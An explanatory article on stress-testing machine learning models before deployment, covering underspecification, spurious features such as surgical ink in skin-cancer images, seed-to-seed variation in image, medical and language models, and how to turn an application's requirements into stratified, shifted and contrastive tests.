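# Stress testing machine learning models for a specific application before deployment

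## What a stress test is and why a held-out score is not enough

Stress testing, in machine learning, means evaluating a trained model on inputs chosen or built to check one aspect of its behaviour. Before buying a program that recognises skin cancer, for example, a hospital might photograph the same moles with a second brand of camera and see whether the diagnoses change. People run stress tests because the held-out score, which papers and product sheets usually report, covers less than most readers assume.

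A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. To train the model, developers collect examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with a label, such as the diagnosis. An algorithm then changes the numbers in small steps until the model's outputs closely match the labels. Parts of this process are random, such as the starting values of the numbers and the order in which the algorithm takes the examples. A number called the random seed determines these random choices, so changing only the seed produces a slightly different model from the same data.

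A model can memorise its training examples, so developers set aside a random part of the data before training and score the finished model only on that part. This is called a held-out test. Some papers call it an iid ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation, because each test case is drawn separately and at random from the same source as the training data.

### What the score guarantees

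We can call that source P and write R(f) for the average error of a model f over all the cases P could produce. We can't compute R(f) directly, but the held-out score estimates it well from a sample, provided that nobody used the sample to tune or select the model. If a model labels 95% of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so its accuracy on further photographs from the same source will very probably be within half a point of 95%.

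So the score guarantees only average performance, and only on future data from the same source. A model with 99% accuracy may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the cases. The second limit matters more, because the hospital cares about the deployment distribution, meaning the mix of inputs and circumstances that will occur in use, and this is rarely P. The clinic may own a different camera or see older patients, or its nurses may frame the picture differently. Any such difference between the training data and later data is a distribution shift. The held-out score sets no limit on the error for cases that occur in deployment but never under P.

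Models with good scores fail in use for at least two separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

### When the training data reward a spurious feature

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. If most of the inked moles in a training set are melanomas, a model that responds to ink will do well. Ink is then a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the label in the training data but not in some settings where people will use the model.

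*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests this directly on a neural network already approved as a medical device in the European market. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 malignant, first without ink and then with ink beside them. The network raised false alarms for 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, as one would expect if ink raises every score. The scores of many benign moles rose past the alarm threshold, but the order of the moles stayed largely intact, since the chance that a random melanoma scored higher than a random benign mole fell only from 0.969 to 0.922.

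Cropping the pictures to the mole cut the false alarms to 3, fewer than on clean skin, so something besides ink in the surroundings probably also caused errors. The sample is small, but the effect of ink is hard to dispute because the same moles were compared with and without it. The researchers suggest that the excess of ink in melanoma training pictures may explain the effect, but they did not test this by retraining.

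A held-out test would not have revealed this problem. Held-out pictures from the same clinics have the same ink beside the same sorts of moles, so responding to ink raises a model's score on them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) describes failures of this kind as the result of a structural mismatch between the training setting and the setting of use. The model that scores best on P is a worse model for the clinic, and training on more data from the same source will only produce that model more reliably.

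The problem persists. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) catalogued ink, rulers, hair and darkened image edges in ISIC 2019, a public dataset of skin images that researchers use for training. As *CAMEO* (2026) explains, clinicians measure the moles that worry them, so a ruler in the image is associated with malignancy regardless of what the mole looks like.

### Underspecification: when the data cannot choose

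Suppose instead that, in the training source, the mole's appearance is enough for the diagnosis and ink adds no information. One model might rely on the mole alone and another partly on the ink, yet both would get the same held-out score. The data provide no basis for choosing the better model, so the random seed may determine which one the hospital receives.

This is underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues apply the word to the whole pipeline, by which they mean the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models whose held-out scores are equally strong. If F is the collection of models that the pipeline could return, and R_min is the lowest average error among them, the near-optimal set is

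F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where ε is a margin too small to matter on the held-out test. Every model in F* looks equally good by the usual standard. The trouble begins when they behave differently elsewhere, because the pipeline then picks one without regard to the difference.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces underspecification to what Leo Breiman in 2001 named the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data equally well. Others use the term more narrowly, for variation in scores between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had a more than 5% risk of falsely claiming that their model beat another. It shows by simulation that variation between seeds increases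 the evidence needed for such a claim.

A team can often tell the two causes apart by training the same model several times with different seeds and testing each copy on the feared condition, as D'Amour and colleagues did in several fields. If only some copies fail, the pipeline is underspecified, and the team already has at least one acceptable model. If all the copies fail alike, models probably score better on the data by using the wrong feature, and the team has to change the data or the training objective. This second inference is weaker, because different seeds may reach only a small part of F*, and a better model could exist that this training procedure rarely produces.

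The pipeline lacks a statement of what people wanted beyond accuracy. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. A requirement, which some papers call a contract, is an explicit statement of how the model must behave in the application, specific enough that a test can show a violation. For example, "Ink beside a benign mole must not change the diagnosis" is a requirement, but "The model should be robust" is too vague to test. Requirements usually come from people who know the work. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), for instance, examines what happens when a prostate-cancer risk model violates requirements that clinicians expect it to meet. A stress test is an evaluation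 on inputs chosen or built to check a requirement that the held-out test does not check.

### The epidemic example

Even a model with only two parameters can be underspecified, as an example in the 2020 preprint by D'Amour and colleagues shows.

The standard SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into the share S who can still catch the disease, the share I who are infectious now, and the share R who have recovered or died. It has two parameters. The transmission rate β governs how fast infectious people infect others, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, so that a fraction 1/D of the infectious leave that group each day:

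dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, S is close to 1, and the middle equation shrinks to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks reveal this difference and next to nothing about β or D separately. Take two candidates:

- β = 0.7 and D = 2 days give 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2 a day.
- β = 0.25 and D = 20 days give 0.25 − 1/20 = 0.2 a day.

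In both, infections double about every three and a half days. The two candidates would therefore tie on a held-out test, in which a statistician hides a random fifth of the early days, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden days.

The peak is another matter. Infections stop rising when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S = 1/(βD). The product βD is the basic reproduction number, r₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(r₀S). Integrating from the start of the outbreak, where S is nearly 1 and I nearly 0, gives I = 1 − S + ln(S)/r₀. Putting in S = 1/r₀ yields the formula that *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) also reaches:

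peak I = 1 − 1/r₀ − ln(r₀)/r₀

For the first candidate, r₀ = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the peak is 1 − 0.714 − 0.240 = 0.045. For the second, r₀ = 0.25 × 20 = 5 and the peak is 1 − 0.200 − 0.322 = 0.478. In a city of a million, 45,000 people would be infectious at the peak under the first candidate and 478,000 under the second.

| | β = 0.7, D = 2 | β = 0.25, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per day at the start | 0.200 | 0.200 |
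| Growth per day once 1% have caught the disease | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| Reproduction number r₀ | 1.4 | 5 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 4.5% | 47.8% |
| Growth per day if β halves at the start | −0.150 | +0.075 |

The last row may matter most to a health minister. If a lockdown halves transmission, the outbreak dies away under the first candidate but keeps doubling about every nine days under the second. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) reaches the same conclusion through a fuller analysis. It finds that the growth rate becomes clear quickly, but that early data are a poor basis for forecasting the effect of measures that cut transmission or speed recovery.

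The curves do separate, and careful fitting could in principle detect the difference. But the second row of the table shows that the difference is still slight when one person in a hundred has caught the disease, and *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) predicts that noise in real data will hide it. Noise can hide the difference for much longer than that. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak with a true reproduction number of 3, added random error to the daily counts and fitted the model 1,000 times. The estimates lay along a line on which β minus the recovery rate was nearly constant, and the reproduction numbers ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data extended to the time when over half the population had been infected. The researchers chose the noise level for illustration,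 so the exact range does not mean much.

In the terms used earlier, the early counts are the training data, and the pairs with β − 1/D = 0.2 are the near-optimal set. The later course of the epidemic, with or without a lockdown, is the deployment distribution. A fitting program will return one pair from the near-optimal set, and its starting values may affect which one.

More counts from the same weeks would not show which pair is right, but knowledge from other sources can. Doctors who follow individual patients can measure how long people stay infectious, so a test can check whether the fitted D agrees with what they observe. If patients recover in a few days, the pair with D = 20 fails the test, however well it fits the counts. Forecasters also use records of earlier outbreaks. *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues,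 2024) shows how to use the size and timing of past peaks to constrain early fits that would otherwise project wildly unrealistic peaks.

### What a pass leaves open

A stress test can show that a model violates a requirement. If the requirement allows no exceptions, one confirmed counterexample is enough, however high the model's held-out score. If the requirement concerns a rate, such as the share of false alarms among moles marked with ink, the tester needs enough cases to rule out chance as the explanation for the violation.

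Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one. A pass covers only the written requirement and the inputs tested, and if those inputs are artificial, it also depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Nor does it show that the model is the best of the near-optimal set, because a test separates two models only on inputs where they disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* formalizes this as the problem of finding the smallest stress test that decides between two candidates.

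Passing a stress test does not show that the next version of the model will pass. If the team retrains with a new seed or another month of data, the pipeline returns a different member of the set, and the old result is little evidence of how it will behave. D'Amour and Heller expect stress tests to need repeating in any case, since both the requirements and the world in which people use the model keep changing. Passing one test also does not rule out failing another. For example, a skin-cancer model that ignores ink may still respond to rulers.

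## How far identically trained models diverge under stress

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained image classifiers, medical models and a language model to see how far copies from the same training pipeline diverge. Their models are old, but later studies follow much the same procedure, some with far more copies.

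### The retraining protocol

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only the random seed or another choice that should not matter.
2. Score every copy on the held-out test and confirm that the scores are nearly equal, so that all the copies belong to the near-optimal set.
3. Run the same stress tests on every copy.
4. Check how large the spread in stress-test results is, whether the held-out score predicts it, and whether it is systematic.

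Teams usually measure spread as the standard deviation of the copies' stress test scores, and compare it with the standard deviation of their scores on the held-out test. An estimate from ten copies is typically off by about a quarter, and one from fifty copies by about a tenth.

D'Amour and colleagues use the Spearman rank correlation to measure how closely the copies' ranking on a stress test matches their ranking on the held-out test. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and is near 0 if they are unrelated. A high value would mean that the team can simply keep the copy with the best held-out score.

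Whether the spread is systematic takes more work, because any finite test produces some spread by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, shows how to subtract the luck. Let εᵢ be the share of copies that misclassify test image i. If errors on different images are independent, the error rate on n images varies between copies with variance

V = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance beyond V means that some copies are really better than others on that kind of input. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Their held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the formula predicts 0.145 from luck alone. That leaves √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for real differences. The best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points, but the copies that scored in the top quarter on one half of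 the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Picking the seed with the best held-out score therefore improves accuracy very little.

### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already pretrained at length on a broader collection, and fine-tuned it 30 separate times. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to one task. They stress tested the models on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet's held-out photographs with artificial damage, here at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

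| Mean accuracy in % (standard deviation in points) | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Chance cannot account for the 2.4-point spread on pixelated images, because with 50,000 test images it contributes at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or 0.18 points. The held-out score did not help predict which models would score highest on the damaged images, since the confidence intervals for all the correlations between the two scores included zero.

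Still, pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, and a lucky seed recovers only about five of them. A team whose users send pixelated pictures would have to change the training data or the model, since choosing a better seed would help little. The ObjectNet result for ResNet-50 is weaker, because the spread between copies was statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.002) but only twice the spread on the held-out test.

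Jordan later trained 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18. After he removed the variation that comes from using a finite test set, the standard deviation between copies was 0.034 points on the held-out test and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. He estimated that a batch of about 50 copies would contain two that differ by more than a point on sketches. The copies did diverge more under this shift, but the differences were modest.

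### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic retinal damage in photographs of the eye, then tested them on a camera type that was missing from the training data. The AUC, the chance that a random diseased eye gets a higher score than a random healthy one, varied more between copies on the new camera than on the held-out test (one-sided p = 0.007). The calibration curves of two copies, which compare the stated probability of disease with the actual share of diseased eyes, nearly coincided on the four familiar cameras but separated on the new one. These results come from 287 photographs and a single new camera, so they show that copies can diverge but provide little evidence of how far they would on other equipment.

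The skin results are the weakest in the study. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that recognises skin conditions and compared their accuracy within groups of patients by skin type. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies for types II and IV than overall. The researchers then shuffled the skin-type labels at random to measure how much variation would arise by chance. The variation for type II was consistent with chance (p = 0.29), and the variation for type IV was less so (p = 0.03). But they tested four types, and the probability that at least one of four independent tests gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance is about 11%. The researchers call the result exploratory, and it gives a hospital reason to run a larger test on its own patients.

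Another model uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine levels in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a broad routine panel, while patients who need closer monitoring may have extra samples taken at other hours. The time of a test and the tests that accompany it can therefore predict injury because of the hospital's routine more than the state of the kidney, and that routine may differ at another hospital.

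The researchers trained 15 copies of the model on records from 703,782 patients, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. Scores on held-out data ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 on a scale that combines the share of injuries caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers then shifted the patients' records to other times of day, and in a second version also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between copies, especially when both changes were made.

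The 15 copies differ in unit type as well as seed, so their spread overstates the effect of the seed alone. Comparing two copies with the same unit type isolates that effect. One copy's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and the decisions that flipped in each copy were mostly for different patients or different times. Not every flip is an error, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carry some medical information.

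Simple models can diverge too. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that any one of a cluster can stand for the rest, and each model used a different set of representatives. The models scored about equally on held-out British participants, but their scores varied much more on participants the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

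### A hundred copies of a language model

BERT is an early language model with 340 million parameters in its large version. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task, producing 100 copies for each task. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The 100 copies' accuracy on held-out data for this task ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%.

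In the training data, a second sentence that shares most of its words with the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. The HANS test contains pairs for which this fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The interval is about as wide as 100 independent models would give, but these models come from only five pretraining runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Held-out accuracy correlated more strongly with accuracy on test sentences with spelling mistakes, at 0.40 and 0.43.

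The copies also differed in their use of gender stereotypes. Each copy rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. The gap between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although their held-out scores on the similarity task all fell between 0.87 and 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the copies' results clustered by pretraining seed, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

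### When held-out and shifted accuracy rise together

A large body of evidence seems to show that accuracy on held-out data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured both for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. On many shifts, plotting one accuracy against the other gave almost exactly a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance (R² = 0.997) among 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and for 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Longer training, more data of the same kind or a larger network moved a model along the line but not off it. If this always held, a team could choose the model with the best held-out score and use stress tests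 only to learn how far accuracy will drop.

Both findings can hold because they concern different ranges of models. If shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a mix of good and bad models, and a line fits with R² = 0.99, the remaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.01 × 10 = 1 point around the line. Among copies of one pipeline, the held-out scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If the line has a slope of 1, those differences account for 0.1 points of the variation in shifted accuracy, while other sources contribute about 1 point. The correlation among the copies is then 0.1/√(0.1² + 1²), or about 0.1, close to what D'Amour and colleagues found for HANS. Random noise in the held-out scores would lower it further. So a better architecture usually does better under the shift too, but held-out scores can't be used to rank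 copies of the same architecture.

The arithmetic does not explain the largest spreads, and for those the kind of shift matters. Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple case. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds of width σ in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and it also displaces their centres by β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

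|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. With α/γ = 0.7, for example, a held-out accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5% and one of 80% becomes about 72%. The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular classifier, so the displacement hurts none of them much.

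The proof requires the direction to be independent of the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simple neural network in which this condition fails. A small displacement chosen to target one copy's random weights roughly tripled that copy's error but left an independently trained copy almost unharmed, although both had the same held-out error. Stress test designers also choose shifts to change features that a model may wrongly rely on, so these shifts are probably more likely than an ordinary new batch of data to expose differences between copies.

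Some real shifts also break the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% on the new slides. Large variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered versions of each image, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

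Later work connects such failures with spurious features. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a spurious correlation bends the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift from a line into a crescent. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse after the shift. This happened when the training data contained both a spurious feature and wrong labels, and the models fitted every label exactly. Stopping training earlier preserved the usual relation.

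To check whether the line holds at its own site before it has any labels from there, a team can use the method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which compares how often pairs of models give the same answer on the held-out data and on the new data. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows almost the same one, and where the relation for accuracy is weak, so is the relation for agreement. But *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that this method systematically overestimates accuracy after the shift when the data contain a spurious correlation. A team that suspects one in its training pictures, such as surgical ink, therefore still needs labelled cases from the clinic.

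### Seed variation in newer language models

Average scores look fairly stable in more recent work. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was consistent across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size whose training had visibly gone wrong.

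Individual answers were less stable, with agreement between seeds settling at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Guessing probably explains part of the disagreement, since models this small get many questions wrong. Measures of gender bias varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute that more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences between the models. The same doubt may apply to some of the stereotype results for BERT.

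*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a larger effect. Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of a small language model on artificial statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each copy to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on examples that mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 copies scored 0.30 or more. Two of these were among the 27 copies with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as a random draw of 27 would give.

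The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for copies in the middle of the range. The researchers traced the differences to the internal map of the cities each copy had formed in pretraining. When they trained two poor copies to imitate a good copy's internal map, accuracy on mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate only its outputs left accuracy at 0.07. Transferring internal representations between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters gave a similar improvement, but the sevenfold range comes from the artificial task.

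A handful of retrainings may not produce a good model even when one is possible. If 15 copies in 278 are good, a team that retrains ten times has a 57% chance of getting no good copies, and may wrongly conclude that any model trained on the data must fail.

Fine-tuning can be unstable even without a stress test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five fine-tuning seeds on standard language benchmarks and found a variance of 18.22 on one task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Copies whose ordinary benchmark scores differ this much fail the second step of the protocol, so the team should make the training more stable before drawing conclusions about underspecification.

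The effect thus persists in language models of up to a few hundred million parameters, mostly in individual answers and in behaviour outside the training data. None of these experiments shows how large it is in the much bigger models behind current commercial assistants. Such evidence is scarce partly because it is expensive to produce. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the original models, estimates that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, but their intermediate versions are not public. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning because of the expense.

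A company that builds on a supplier's pretrained model can repeat only the fine-tuning. The variation among its copies will probably understate how much the whole pipeline can vary, because the pretraining seed mattered in both the BERT and city experiments.

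## Turning an application's requirements into tests

A team that knows copies of a model diverge still has to work out which differences matter for its application. It starts by describing the conditions of use and listing what could go wrong and who would be harmed. It then writes the requirements and chooses data and a pass threshold for each one.

Screening for diabetic eye disease is one example. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before the patient notices anything, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with more than mild damage to an eye doctor. Suppose a programme has a model that makes this decision well on photographs from hospital eye clinics, and now wants to use it in community clinics, which have a different make of camera and older patients. Real studies inform the thresholds for this imaginary programme.

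### Describing the conditions of use

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to describe a device's intended users and their training, where they will use it, which input equipment is compatible, and how its output will be used in clinical decisions. FDA lists a final version among its planned guidance.

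For the eye programme, this description would reveal several changes. Hospital technicians widened the pupils with drops before taking the picture, whereas nurses in the community clinics will take it without the drops. More of the eyes they photograph will have cataracts than in the hospitals, and no eye doctor will be in the building. Each change could make the model fail, so each is a candidate for a test.

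Makers of automated vehicles formally describe such conditions in an operational design domain. The British standards body BSI, following the engineering society SAE, defines this in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. These may include limits on weather, area and time of day, and road features that must be present or absent. A shuttle's domain might be one business park, in daylight, without snow, at up to 30 km/h. The standard ISO 34503 (2023) sets out a common hierarchy of conditions and a format for writing them down.

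According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the maker must then show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. If the maker can't show this, it may have to narrow the domain.

BSI (2023) has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions that a vehicle may meet where people deploy it. These can include conditions outside the design domain, such as snow on the business park that the engineers did not plan for. Comparing the two domains shows which conditions need a test and which need a rule that keeps the system from operating in them.

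The eye programme can use the same scheme. Its domain might be photographs of adults with diabetes, taken with either of two named cameras and clear enough for a human to read. Its safe state is to send the photograph to a human grader. But while a car can sense snow, the retinal model receives only a photograph and can't detect that the patient has no diabetes, so the clinic's staff or booking software has to check conditions like this.

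### From hazards to requirements

A hazard is a way in which using the model could cause harm. Recording who each hazard could harm is useful because the people who choose the threshold are often not the ones harmed if it is too lax. The programme might identify five hazards and set a requirement for each.

| Hazard | Who bears it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses disease in pictures from the new camera | Patients, who may wait a year or more for the next screening | Catch at least 85% of patients who need referral |
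| The model raises too many false alarms | Patients who travel for nothing, and everyone waiting at the eye hospital | Clear at least 88% of patients who need no referral |
| The model misses more disease in one group | That group, such as patients over 75 | Catch at least 80% in every listed group |
| The decision depends on the make of camera | Patients at clinics with the less suitable camera | Change at most 5% of decisions when only the camera changes |
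| The model calls an unreadable picture healthy | Often patients with cataracts, which blur the picture | Refuse at least 95% of pictures that human graders can't read |

The first two thresholds are for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the model catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The specificity threshold can come from the eye hospital's capacity. Suppose the programme screens 10,000 people a year, 1,000 of them need referral, and the hospital can see 2,000 referrals. If the model catches about 900 of the 1,000, the hospital has room for 1,100 false alarms among the 9,000 healthy people. The specificity must be at least 1 − 1,100/9,000, or about 88%.

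Setting the sensitivity threshold requires a judgement about how many missed cases are tolerable, and results from existing products can inform it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* gives trial results for two products on the American market. The first autonomous system that the FDA approved had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and a later one, EyeArt, had 96% and 88%. A threshold of 85% is therefore achievable, but a model that just meets it would miss 150 of the 1,000 people who need referral.

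FDA recommends that manufacturers set the criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically. Otherwise, a team that sees a sensitivity of 83% will be tempted to justify a threshold of 80%. Newer kinds of measurement may not yet have a clinical basis for a threshold. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) scored language models on three dimensions of safety, but cautions that nobody has calibrated the scores against clinical outcomes. No model did best on all three. The paper suggests that an emergency triage system might prioritize resistance to irrelevant information, while a system that reconciles radiology reports most needs to keep its answer stable when the reports contradict each other.

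### Three kinds of test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes stratified, shifted and contrastive tests. In the notation below, f is the model, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures error, for example as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

**Stratified tests** compute the same metric within subgroups. The team picks an attribute A, such as age band, and averages the error over the n_a test cases for which A has the value a:

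R_a(f) = (1/n_a) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over cases with Aᵢ = a

A stratified test works only for recorded attributes. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised retinal images without ages or other patient details, so nobody can tell from them whether the system misses more disease in older people. A stratified test will also miss a spurious feature that is equally common in every group, because the feature raises the score in all of them.

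**Shifted tests** measure average performance on a new distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a chosen way:

R_P′(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P′

The team can make P′ by replacing each existing input x with a transformed version T(x), such as a blurred copy. It can also collect new data, such as photographs from the community clinics. New data are more realistic but usually differ in several ways at once. If the model does worse in the community clinics, the cause could be the camera, the undilated pupils or the patients' ages.

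Transformed inputs isolate one cause but may not resemble the real change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared standard corruptions with images edited to look as if they came from another scanner. In one comparison, the models did better on real images from the new scanner, an improvement that the edited images predicted but the standard corruptions did not. Edited images were less dependable when the researchers changed the patient's recorded sex instead. They predicted the direction of the real change in 83% of combinations of model and shift, and no method consistently matched the real results for models tested on female patients.

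**Contrastive tests** compare the model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one respect. If T is a change that should make no difference, the test counts how often the decision changes:

V(f) = (1/n) × number of cases where f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual decisions change. Suppose a model grades 900 of 1,000 patients' photographs correctly with the old camera and 900 with the new one, but 50 correct decisions have become wrong and 50 wrong ones correct. A shifted test would show no change in accuracy, while a contrastive test would show that switching cameras changed the grades of 100 patients.

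The formula for V contains no labels, so a team can run the test on photographs that no doctor has graded. However, the test measures consistency but not correctness, so a model that classifies every eye as healthy gets a perfect score. The test is also valid only for changes that don't affect the correct answer. Heavy blur can erase the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early disease, in which case the model should change its answer.

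In other contrastive tests, the output should change. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on medical questions with images, then removed the images. Accuracy stayed high, which suggests that the models were getting many answers from the wording of the questions. A tester who saw only the ordinary score would have assumed that those answers came from reading the images.

### CheckList and its successors

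Software engineers have long tested programs by their behaviour, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this practice to language models with a tool called CheckList. The user fills in a grid. Its rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test:

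- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food" for negation.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to the complaint must not make its rating more positive.

Templates produce many test cases at once. The user writes "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each slot, and the tool generates the combinations. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment analysis service failed 76.4% of the sentences from this template. Replacing place names changed the service's rating in 20.8% of cases.

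CheckList also found a large difference between two research models with similar accuracy on held-out data. BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%, but on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

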